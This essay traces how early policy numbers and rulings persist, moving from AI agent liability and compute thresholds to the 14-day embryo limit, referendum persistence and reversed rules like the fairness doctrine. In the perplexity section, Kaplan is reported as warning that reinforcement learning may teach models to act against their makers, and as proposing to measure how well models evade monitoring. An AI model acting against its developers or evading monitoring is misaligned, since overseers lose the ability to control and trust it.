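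Knowing who accessed a website doesn't settle who should be liable when a badly designed agent causes harm. A driver uses a car, but the manufacturer may still have to pay if the brakes fail. The Ninth Circuit deliberately left the question of liability to other cases. In California, the statute that stops defendants from blaming an autonomous system also covers developers.

Another appeals court could stop the idea from spreading by giving more weight to control than to the path of the data. New evidence about Perplexity's servers could have a similar effect. A settlement would not, because it would end the lawsuit but normally leave the August opinion published.

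Shops may also make the ruling matter less by blocking agents themselves, as Amazon did with Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Unlike robots.txt, which an agent can ignore, a block is enforced, but it works only if the shop can recognise the agent. Amazon's terms of use have required agents to identify themselves since March 2026. If a court enforces that requirement, Amazon could lose its hacking claim and still get most of what it wanted.

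## A convenient number becomes the boundary: the 14-day embryo limit and AI compute thresholds

The judges in the Amazon case had to decide what "access" means because Congress never defined it. A numerical limit avoids most such arguments. Anyone with the records can tell whether a laboratory has kept a human embryo for more than 14 days, or whether a developer has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Other governments have adopted both limits, often without the reasoning behind them.

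### Why 14 days

In the 1970s Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, asked the American government for money to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory and check the embryos for genetic damage. Officials referred the question to an Ethics Advisory Board. In May 1979, less than a year after the birth of the first "test-tube baby" in England, the board advised that such research was acceptable under certain conditions. One was that no laboratory should keep an embryo for more than 14 days after fertilisation, which is about when an embryo in the womb finishes implanting. The government never acted on the advice or gave Soupart his grant, and it let the board lapse the next year.

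A British committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock chose the same limit in 1984, for a different reason. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. It marks the future axis of the body, and once it has formed, the embryo rarely splits into twins. One can therefore argue that before this point there is no particular individual to protect.

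The committee admitted that biology did not single out one stage as the right place to stop, but wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation. Warnock later remarked that everyone can count to 14, and a count of days had the advantage that an inspector could check it against a laboratory's records.

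People could also agree on the 14-day limit while disagreeing about what an embryo is. Someone could support it because of implantation, because of the primitive streak, or because research needed some limit. Three of the sixteen members of Warnock's committee still opposed all research on embryos.

### A limit that no laboratory could reach

In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research in Britain, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament instead passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act forbids anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and it presumes that this has happened by the end of 14 days. The limit therefore applies even to an embryo that develops slowly and has no streak by then.

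By 2016 at least a dozen countries had put the limit into law, including Sweden, Australia and Canada. China and the United States had it in guidelines, as did the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body whose guidance many scientists follow even where no law applies. But Germany banned research that destroys embryos, and Switzerland set its limit at seven days.

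The limit was easy to agree on partly because it did not restrict scientists' work at the time. For decades, embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much beyond a week, so limits of 14, 17 or 21 days would have allowed the same experiments. Then in 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

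Scientists soon began asking to culture embryos past 14 days. In May 2021 the ISSCR took this off its list of prohibited experiments without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country. Where the public supported longer culture and the law allowed it, specialist committees could then consider individual projects. The change had no effect in countries where the 14-day limit was law.

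In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the limit to 28 days, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024. Both countries would have to change their laws to do so. Researchers want to study the third and fourth weeks because many miscarriages and birth defects begin then. After about 28 days they can use tissue from terminated pregnancies, so they need laboratory embryos less. This supports a limit near four weeks, but not 28 days over 27 or 30.

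Opponents object that a limit is worthless if scientists can move it as soon as they can reach it. That complaint is fair against anyone who defended 14 days as a moral principle while it did not restrict them, but less fair against Warnock's committee, which said openly that it was choosing a line because there had to be one.

The rule also counts days from fertilisation, a problem that a longer limit would not solve. In 2023 researchers used stem cells to make structures that resemble a 14-day embryo, without egg or sperm. Such models can skip early stages of development, so their age in days is a poor measure of how far they have developed. British scientists responded in 2024 with a voluntary code under which a committee sets a limit for each project.

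The choice of 14 days passes the tests of availability and duration, because rival limits had serious support, other countries adopted different ones, and researchers have worked under the 14-day limit for decades. It is harder to call the decision small, because embryo research was a major public controversy, but few people outside the committee cared whether the number was 14 or 17.

### Counting the operations

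Governments now use a similar limit to decide which AI models need special rules. They set the limit in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

A rough estimate needs two figures. A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model predicts the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

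training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) would need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the limit in California's law. With 16 trillion tokens, it would need 9.6 × 10^25, just under the limit.

Developers can do this calculation before they start training, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. The calculation has to allow for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of them, its total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

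### Why 10^26 in Washington and 10^25 in Brussels

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not explain either number. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, at about 2 × 10^25, so the general threshold was probably meant to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

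The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models should be covered and to keep the definition up to date. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary issued the first definition. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with the same figure but never finalized it.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this poses "systemic risk", and its maker must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission explained in December 2023 that the threshold would capture the most advanced models of the day, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

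Neither explanation covers what a model becomes able to do at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Both numbers reflect the state of the industry in late 2023, and in each case the drafters chose a round power of ten that put GPT-4 on the side of the line they wanted.

### How the American number outlived the order

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. By then the figure had appeared in a California bill, *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought rules for the largest and most expensive models would give people false confidence about smaller ones.

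Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advised the state to ensure it could replace the measure as well as change the number. Citing the history of the internet, they also warned that early governance choices can create lasting path dependence.

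In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires developers of "frontier models" to publish information about them, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, as well as that used for the original training.

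New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, so a stopgap from an order that lasted less than 15 months is now part of the law in two of the largest American states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The definition may soon matter more. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. A company below the threshold avoids some paperwork today, but under mandatory standards it could avoid much more than that.

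### Capable models below the line

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between the two keeps changing. Better data and methods let a small model do what used to take a large one. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted many of these limits the same year, but still recommended compute as a first filter. They argued that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should determine what the developers have to do.

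Hooker's objection became much more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this count includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does. Some of the most capable models in the world were therefore not "frontier models" under Californian law.

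The statement covers most, but not all, of Anthropic's models. In a comment replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thought the largest ones had probably used more compute. A company that has trained one such model still counts as a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a report on the release of each frontier model, so a company can release a powerful model just under the threshold without that report.

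Nesov also gave a hypothetical example of how fast a threshold can go out of date. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods then make training three times as efficient. A developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and the law would treat it differently even though it was just as dangerous.

The European threshold has held up better because it was lower. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations is still far above Europe's 10^25. But as training budgets grow, the European rule will cover more and more ordinary models.

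### Perplexity as the next number

OpenAI has proposed a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own measurements, of a kind that developers normally keep secret.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten each time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which in this example falls from about 2.30 to 2.08. They measure perplexity or loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large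 amount of text.

Compute thresholds miss gains from more efficient methods, which can improve a model's perplexity even if its compute stays the same. A limit on perplexity would fix this fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

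On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, turned the idea into a proposal for limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

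Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, in which a higher capability score is better and a lower loss is better:

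| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same.

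Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a company could, at almost no cost, alter its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Compute is harder to disguise, because a large training run needs real chips and electricity.

His third objection is that limiting the safer stage of training could make a riskier stage more attractive. A company that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach a model to act against its makers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

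Kaplan works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor with its own proposals for slowing AI development, but his examples are OpenAI's models. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's graph similarly. The graph shows little change in pretraining over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time. But loss has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss is still worth tracking.

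A limit on loss would also be hard to apply in practice, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). One can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common limit would need a common test text, which companies would have to keep out of their training data. Even then, nobody knows which abilities appear at which level of loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph.

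Kaplan would keep loss as one measure but also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but harder to express in one figure that a legislator could put in a bill. Altman has already suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help developers meet their commitment to the White House to establish safety standards. If those standards included a perplexity figure before anyone had settled Kaplan's objections, other governments could easily copy it, as they did with 10^26.

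### Why numbers travel without their reasons

Legislators can fit a number into a single clause of a statute and vote for it without agreeing on why it is right. A reason takes longer to explain and gives opponents something to dispute. Drafters who copy a number from another government also avoid having to defend a new one. Companies that operate in several places prefer a common definition because they only have to check once whether it covers them. Even Utah's pilot scheme for AI prescribing relaxes its checks at round numbers of patients.

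Later officials need to know the reasons for a number to judge when to change it. The case for 10^26 depended on the models that existed in 2023, so it should have stopped applying once newer models replaced them. Warnock's argument about the primitive streak depends on embryology, which has not changed in the same way, so the 14-day limit did not become less justified just because laboratories could keep embryos longer.

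Lawmakers who expect a number to go out of date can provide for its revision, but such provisions differ greatly in strength. California's provisions became weaker with each attempt. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology may only advise the legislature, according to a later Assembly analysis. Its first annual report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

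The advice may also favour the existing measure. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two. Tests of a finished model's abilities do badly on the first, even if they measure danger much better. Orrick adds that the review was a response to "scope creep", the worry that the law would cover too many developers as computing got cheaper. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite problem, that the law would cover too few.

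The European Commission has more power because it can change the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose one. Officials can therefore correct misclassifications in individual cases while they decide whether to replace the threshold.

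A revision clause helps most when it names someone who can act without new legislation, lets them change the measure as well as the number, and sets a date for doing so. Speed matters particularly for AI. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. A clause that officials can use quickly makes it safer to act early with a poor measure.

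Letting officials change a limit can also undermine it when its main purpose is reassurance. Britain's 1990 Act let ministers add new purposes for embryo research by regulation, and they did so in 2001 to allow work on stem cells, but it gave them no power to extend the 14-day limit. That made the limit harder to correct, but many people accepted embryo research only because they believed that scientists and ministers could not move the line on their own. Hardly anyone's trust in AI regulation depends on the compute threshold staying at 10^26, so letting officials change it would do much less harm.

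## Why small decisions last, and how long policies have been measured to last

The 10^26-operation figure outlived the order that introduced it because legislators copied it. Many decisions in the earlier cases lasted for other reasons, and why a rule lasts affects how it might end. It gets harder every year to change a rule that companies have built their products around, but one that survives because everyone has forgotten it may end as soon as a scandal draws attention to it.

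### Increasing returns

The economist Paul David made the subject famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the layout that typists knew, so each purchase made the next one more likely. (Critics dispute whether a better layout lost.)

Pierson summarises four conditions that W. Brian Arthur identified as producing such increasing returns. The technology is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people choose whichever technology they expect to become dominant. Robots.txt met the last three. Administrators learned to write the file, each crawler that obeyed it made writing one more worthwhile, and by mid-1994 developers could see that it would become the usual method. But robots.txt cost almost nothing to set up, so a company has little investment to lose by abandoning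 it.

The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four conditions also apply to institutions, because people adapt to what existing rules reward. If the rules reward piracy, he observed, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They then have a reason to oppose new rules.

Pierson thinks politics is even more prone to increasing returns than the economy. A broadcaster who disliked the Radio Act could not choose another legislature the way an employee who dislikes the boss can look for another job. Politics also has nothing like a price to show that a policy is failing, and most voters take part only now and then. Politicians have little reason to accept a reform's immediate drawbacks if the benefits will arrive after they leave office.

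Roe (1996) argues in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics* that very inefficient results tend to die out, but that early accidents help determine which of the tolerable ones survive. The 14-day limit on embryo research fits this pattern, since a 17-day limit would have worked about as well.

### What an early draw is worth

The Polya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black and gains another of whichever colour is drawn, shows how much more an early event can matter than a late one. Suppose it now holds n balls, of which r are red. The next draw is red with probability r/n, which would raise the red share to (r + 1)/(n + 1). Otherwise the red share falls to r/(n + 1). The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is:

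(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

So the best forecast of the red share after any future draw is the present share, and the same is true of the long-run share. A draw therefore changes the expected long-run share by as much as it changes the present share.

| Urn before a red draw | Expected long-run red share afterwards | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|
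| 1 red, 1 black | 66.7% | 75% |
| 50 red, 50 black | 50.5% | 54% |

A red draw at the start raises the expected share of red by almost 17 percentage points. The same draw from an evenly split urn of 100 balls raises it by half a point. But with a fair coin, the first toss counts no more than the hundredth, and early luck tends to average out.

Even after that first draw, red ends up in the minority one time in four. An early decision can therefore be the most influential event in a process without determining the result.

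The model's most serious omission is deliberate reversal, such as a legislature repealing a statute or a court overruling a decision, because balls are never removed from the urn. Every draw also adds exactly one ball, so the model can't represent a single Supreme Court ruling outweighing dozens of trial rulings. It doesn't allow new colours either, so it can't show how a new technique can make an old rule irrelevant, as happened when plant breeders learned to insert genes without using a plant pest.

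Finally, the urn can settle at any mixture, while Pierson suspects that many social processes have only two possible endings. A legal question such as whether copyright covers computer programs is closer to the two-ending case. The urn therefore illustrates well why timing matters, but its percentages can't be applied to any particular law.

### What keeps a rule in place

When people make investments that depend on a rule, as software companies did once they could count on copyright, those investments can keep the rule in place long after the original equipment is gone. No railway still uses track or trains from the early nineteenth century, but railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new piece has to fit the old gauge. New software licences similarly have to fit older code and contracts. But investment doesn't always preserve a rule. The US Supreme Court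 ended patents on isolated human genes after companies had relied on them for about thirty years.

Some of the people who gain from a rule organise to defend it, as advertising companies did with third-party cookies. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that existing policies shape later politics (*Policy Feedback*, Béland, Campbell and Weaver, 2022). Pierson adds that the winners of an early contest may use their new authority to rewrite other rules in their favour, so a small advantage can grow.

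Once formed, such groups can last for decades. Pierson reports a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than one per cent of the population (half that for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. These were unusually successful organisations, so the figures are weak evidence about the average trade association.

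Later courts follow earlier ones, as most did after *Zeran*. Hathaway finds three kinds of path dependence in this practice. First, each decision makes similar ones more likely, a form of increasing returns. Second, judges have to adapt the doctrine they inherit, so even sudden changes in the law start from existing law. Third, the order in which courts consider competing answers can change the result.

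The order in which a court compares options can change the outcome. For example, three judges might choose between rules A, B and C by majority vote, comparing two at a time. One judge ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the court starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Real judges' preferences are rarely so circular, but the order of questions did affect Amazon's case against Perplexity, where the appeal judges did not have to decide the question of permission because of the ruling on access.

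Precedent also makes it harder for courts to adjust when conditions change. *The Path Dependence of the Law* (2009), a chapter in a collection edited by Steven Burton, suggests that precedent may even discourage courts from noticing the change. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. New technologies are an obvious case, because the first judges to rule on them know the least about them. But companies would then find it harder to predict what the law allows.

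A rule is harder to change once other jurisdictions have copied it, because each must amend its own version. If Britain extended its 14-day limit on embryo research, scientists in Australia and Canada would still have to stop at 14 days. Companies that prefer a common rule also have a reason to resist a change in only one of them.

Repeal usually takes many steps, and opponents can stop it at any of them. If a bill needs approval from four bodies, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of approving it, it passes only 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The chance is higher if the same party controls several of the bodies, because they are then more likely to agree. Courts can also undo a change to a regulation. The 1987 plant-pest rule came back after a judge struck down its replacement.

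Finally, small decisions can last because people stop paying attention to them. The forgotten robots.txt lines that Kahle described may have no defenders, but they stay in place until someone thinks to remove them.

### More than 800 close votes

Case histories over-represent decisions that lasted. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, avoided this problem by starting from votes rather than from surviving policies. He traced more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close US referendums since 1900, according to the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

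Freitas-Groff's motivating example was the income tax. When he published the paper in November 2023, Oregon had one and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. He wanted to know whether it was typical for policy choices to last that long.

Freitas-Groff used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. Comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would mostly show that popular policies last. Policies that win 50.5 per cent of the vote are, on average, about as popular as those that win 49.5 per cent, but only the first group becomes law. If the two groups still differ decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

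Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, against just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed, according to the author's summary, *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023). Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap closed much more slowly.

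These results give a rough estimate of how often a vote changes which policies are in force much later, which individual cases seldom can. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to be in force later, then out of 100 closely contested policies, about 40 would be in force a century later whichever way the vote went, and about 20 would not be in force either way. The vote would determine whether the remaining 40 or so were in force.

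The hundred-year figure is the most striking result, but it has the least evidence because only votes from before about 1924 were old enough to count. The 20-year figure can be estimated from roughly a century of votes.

Charities that campaign for new laws have often assumed that a victory brings a law forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average, although this extrapolates beyond his data. Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on the summary that the five-year assumption may already account for laws that remain in force but stop mattering. Freitas-Groff replied that he could see using 50 to 100 years, but that five or ten was far too low.

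### Which policies lasted

Freitas-Groff also checked whether some kinds of policy were more persistent than others. Persistence here means how much the original vote still affects whether the policy is in force.

| Feature of the policy | Relation to persistence |
|---|---|
| Importance, as judged on a five-point scale | None found |
| Official forecast of its effect on public finances | None found |
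| Topic and political leaning | Little difference |
| More news coverage before the election period | Less persistence |
| More people directly affected | Less persistence |

The results for importance are evidence against the idea that old policies survive because they are trivial and nobody bothers to repeal them. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete from the analysis made the estimated effect larger, because states often repeal such policies.

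The results for news coverage support the idea that obscure decisions deserve more attention than they get. But Freitas-Groff does not consider the difference dramatic. Every policy in his sample was also on a statewide ballot, so even the least noticed probably had a larger audience than John Banzhaf's application to register a computer program. The study therefore can't show how long a truly obscure decision lasts.

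Zach Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to fading attention. A question tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and the people who might have repealed a measure that narrowly passed, or revived one that narrowly failed, turn to other things. He built a formal model around this "time-varying political interest" (Stanford IRISS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*). If he is right, many laws are in force, or absent, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want.

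He found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies generated their own support over time. This fits poorly with theories of policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters, but it doesn't refute them, because an average over 800 policies on many subjects can hide a strong effect in a few. Software copyright and advertising cookies had whole industries built on them, which is probably not true of most ballot measures. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that an old rule has powerful defenders, because sometimes a rule lasts when nobody has tried to change it.

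### How far the result extends

The comparison works only for close votes. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) illustrates this with school spending referendums. Narrow approval raised local house prices, but decisive approval could have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect, because places that vote decisively may differ from evenly split ones.

Freitas-Groff checked this in two ways. In states where a referendum needs more than a simple majority, the results were broadly similar. In a later version of the paper, he simulated policies with more than 55 per cent support, and their persistence after 100 years was about a quarter smaller. This makes sense, since a popular policy that fails once is more likely to pass eventually. By the same reasoning, a court's unanimous ruling on an easy question probably changes less than a split decision on a hard one,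 because another court would soon have reached the same result.

Repeated votes also make long-term effects hard to measure. If a town narrowly rejects a proposal and approves a similar one two years later, later outcomes reflect both votes. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) describes separating the two as the key challenge for studies of long-term effects. Freitas-Groff's main figure includes such second attempts, so it measures the effect of one vote when the losers are free to try again. He also estimated that the effect would be about 60 percentage points if nobody tried again. That estimate depends on the strong assumption that a first victory has the same effect as a later one.

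The difference between 40 and 60 points matters in court cases too. If Jason Allen loses his suit over a Midjourney picture, other artists can bring the same question to other courts, which limits how much his case can decide. If only one party has the money or interest to pursue a question, courts may never hear it again.

The pattern was similar in smaller samples of federal legislation and of referendums outside the United States, which were followed for shorter periods. But proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and there were signs of the same with taxes. Freitas-Groff suspects that policies persist less when legislators can negotiate over how strict they are. Legislators could easily negotiate over a compute threshold, whereas a rule that an author must be human leaves less room for compromise.

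As far as anyone has measured, the effects of electing a particular politician don't last as long as the effects of a policy. The same kind of comparison, applied to close elections, shows that the result affects the votes cast by whoever holds the seat, for more than a decade in the House of Representatives and more than two decades in the Senate.

### How long precedents stay in use

The evidence on court rulings is weaker because it consists mostly of citations. Broughman found that courts still cite most overridden decisions as controlling ten years later, which suggests that precedents fade slowly even when a legislature has tried to get rid of them. But a citation shows only that a decision remains in use. Without the decision, judges might have reached the same result and cited something else.

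Some precedents last much longer than ten years. Allen relies on a Supreme Court decision of 1884, and a 1908 ruling about piano rolls was still an obstacle to registering software in 1964. These examples don't show how long precedents last on average, because lawyers have no reason to mention the thousands of old rulings that nobody uses.

A better study would resemble the one on referendums. American appeals courts usually assign judges to cases at random, so researchers could compare legal questions that happened to go to panels with different leanings and check decades later whether the law still differed between regions. *Zeran* would otherwise be a good candidate, but nearly every other court followed it, so no region was left with a different rule.

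### From state ballots to AI

A state law remains in force until somebody repeals it, but an organization can simply stop following a technical standard, as the Internet Archive did with robots.txt. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies are also less persistent than laws, though he has no comparable estimates. His guess may be wrong for defaults that other companies depend on, since the default of accepting third-party cookies has lasted longer in Chrome than many statutes do. Fewer outsiders depend on a chatbot developer's internal rule about what its model may discuss, so that rule should be easier to change.

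Freitas-Groff mentions research in which presidents' executive orders were repealed even less often than the policies in his own study, although President Biden's order on AI was short-lived. That research doesn't show whether a later president would have issued the same order anyway, so it doesn't measure how much influence the orders had.

His explanation also suggests that AI rules may not last as long as the average ballot measure. Policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted less often, and public interest in AI has grown since the first rules appeared. But that interest may not extend to every clause. Legislators focused on superintelligence, for example, may never reconsider how the Copyright Office treats prompts.

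AI rules are also very new. Many of the referendum policies that failed at first passed within a few years or decades, so a decision from 2023 is still in the period when reversals are most common. If a rule survives until the 2040s, there will be much stronger evidence that it is locked in.

A rule can also stay in force after technology has made it obsolete. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies may lose their effect more often this way than through repeal. California's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, could remain in the statute for decades while developers build dangerous models with less computation. A study like his would count the threshold as having lasted, even if the law no longer covered the models it was meant for.

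## Early decisions that were reversed, and objections to the idea of lock-in

Some early decisions about a technology do end, though it can take decades. The American fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters air opposing views, lasted 38 years. A rule that stopped states from making distant sellers collect sales tax lasted 51 years. A ban on some genetic experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lasted about half a year.

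### How the fairness doctrine ended

The Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to present contrasting views on them. A station that ignored these duties could lose its licence. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fairness Doctrine* traces the idea back to 1928.

In 1982 WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements that called a nuclear power plant a "sound investment". A local peace group complained that viewers had not heard the other side, and the FCC agreed. The station's owner replied that the FCC's fairness doctrine was unconstitutional. By then the commissioners also had doubts about the doctrine. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1989) describes a 1985 report in which they documented 60 instances of the doctrine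 discouraging stations from covering controversy. They kept it anyway, partly because they thought Congress might have required it by law.

Whether Congress had required the FCC to keep the fairness doctrine depended on a sentence that mentioned it in passing, in a 1959 statute about political candidates in news programmes. In 1986 a federal appeals court decided that the sentence did not require the FCC to keep the doctrine. The next year Congress passed a bill that would have required the FCC to keep it, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. Supporters could not find the votes to override him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Scraps 38-Yr. Fairness Doctrine for Broadcasters*.

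That August the FCC voted 4-0 to abolish the doctrine. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision in *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) as a policy choice the agency was free to make, without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. If Congress had written the 1959 sentence as a command, the commissioners could not have acted alone.

The FCC originally justified the doctrine partly by the shortage of frequencies, but cable and satellite television had weakened that argument by the 1980s. A change of personnel also mattered. Mark Fowler, who chaired the FCC when it published the 1985 report, had worked on Reagan's presidential campaigns, according to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*. Two related rules, on personal attacks and political editorials, lasted until 2000, although broadcasters had asked the FCC to repeal them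 in the same month it abolished the doctrine.

### How states won the right to tax online sales

In 1967 the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not make a mail-order company collect tax on sales to Illinois residents unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop or sales staff. The Court kept this rule in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), another mail-order case. Online shopping barely existed then, but the rule later covered it too.

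Customers still owed the tax, but few paid it. California estimated that it collected 4 per cent of the tax owed. An online seller with no staff or buildings in a state could therefore undercut local shops by the amount of the tax. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that state and local governments could have gained $8 billion to $13 billion in 2017 by making all distant sellers collect the tax.

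Congress could have changed the rule at any time. A bill to do so passed the Senate in 2013 but died in the House. Walsh recounts in *Court expands states’ ability to require internet retailers to collect sales tax* that Justice Anthony Kennedy then more or less invited a test case. South Dakota, which has no income tax, wrote a law in 2016 to provide that case. The state's lawyers conceded that they had to lose in the lower courts, because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own decision.

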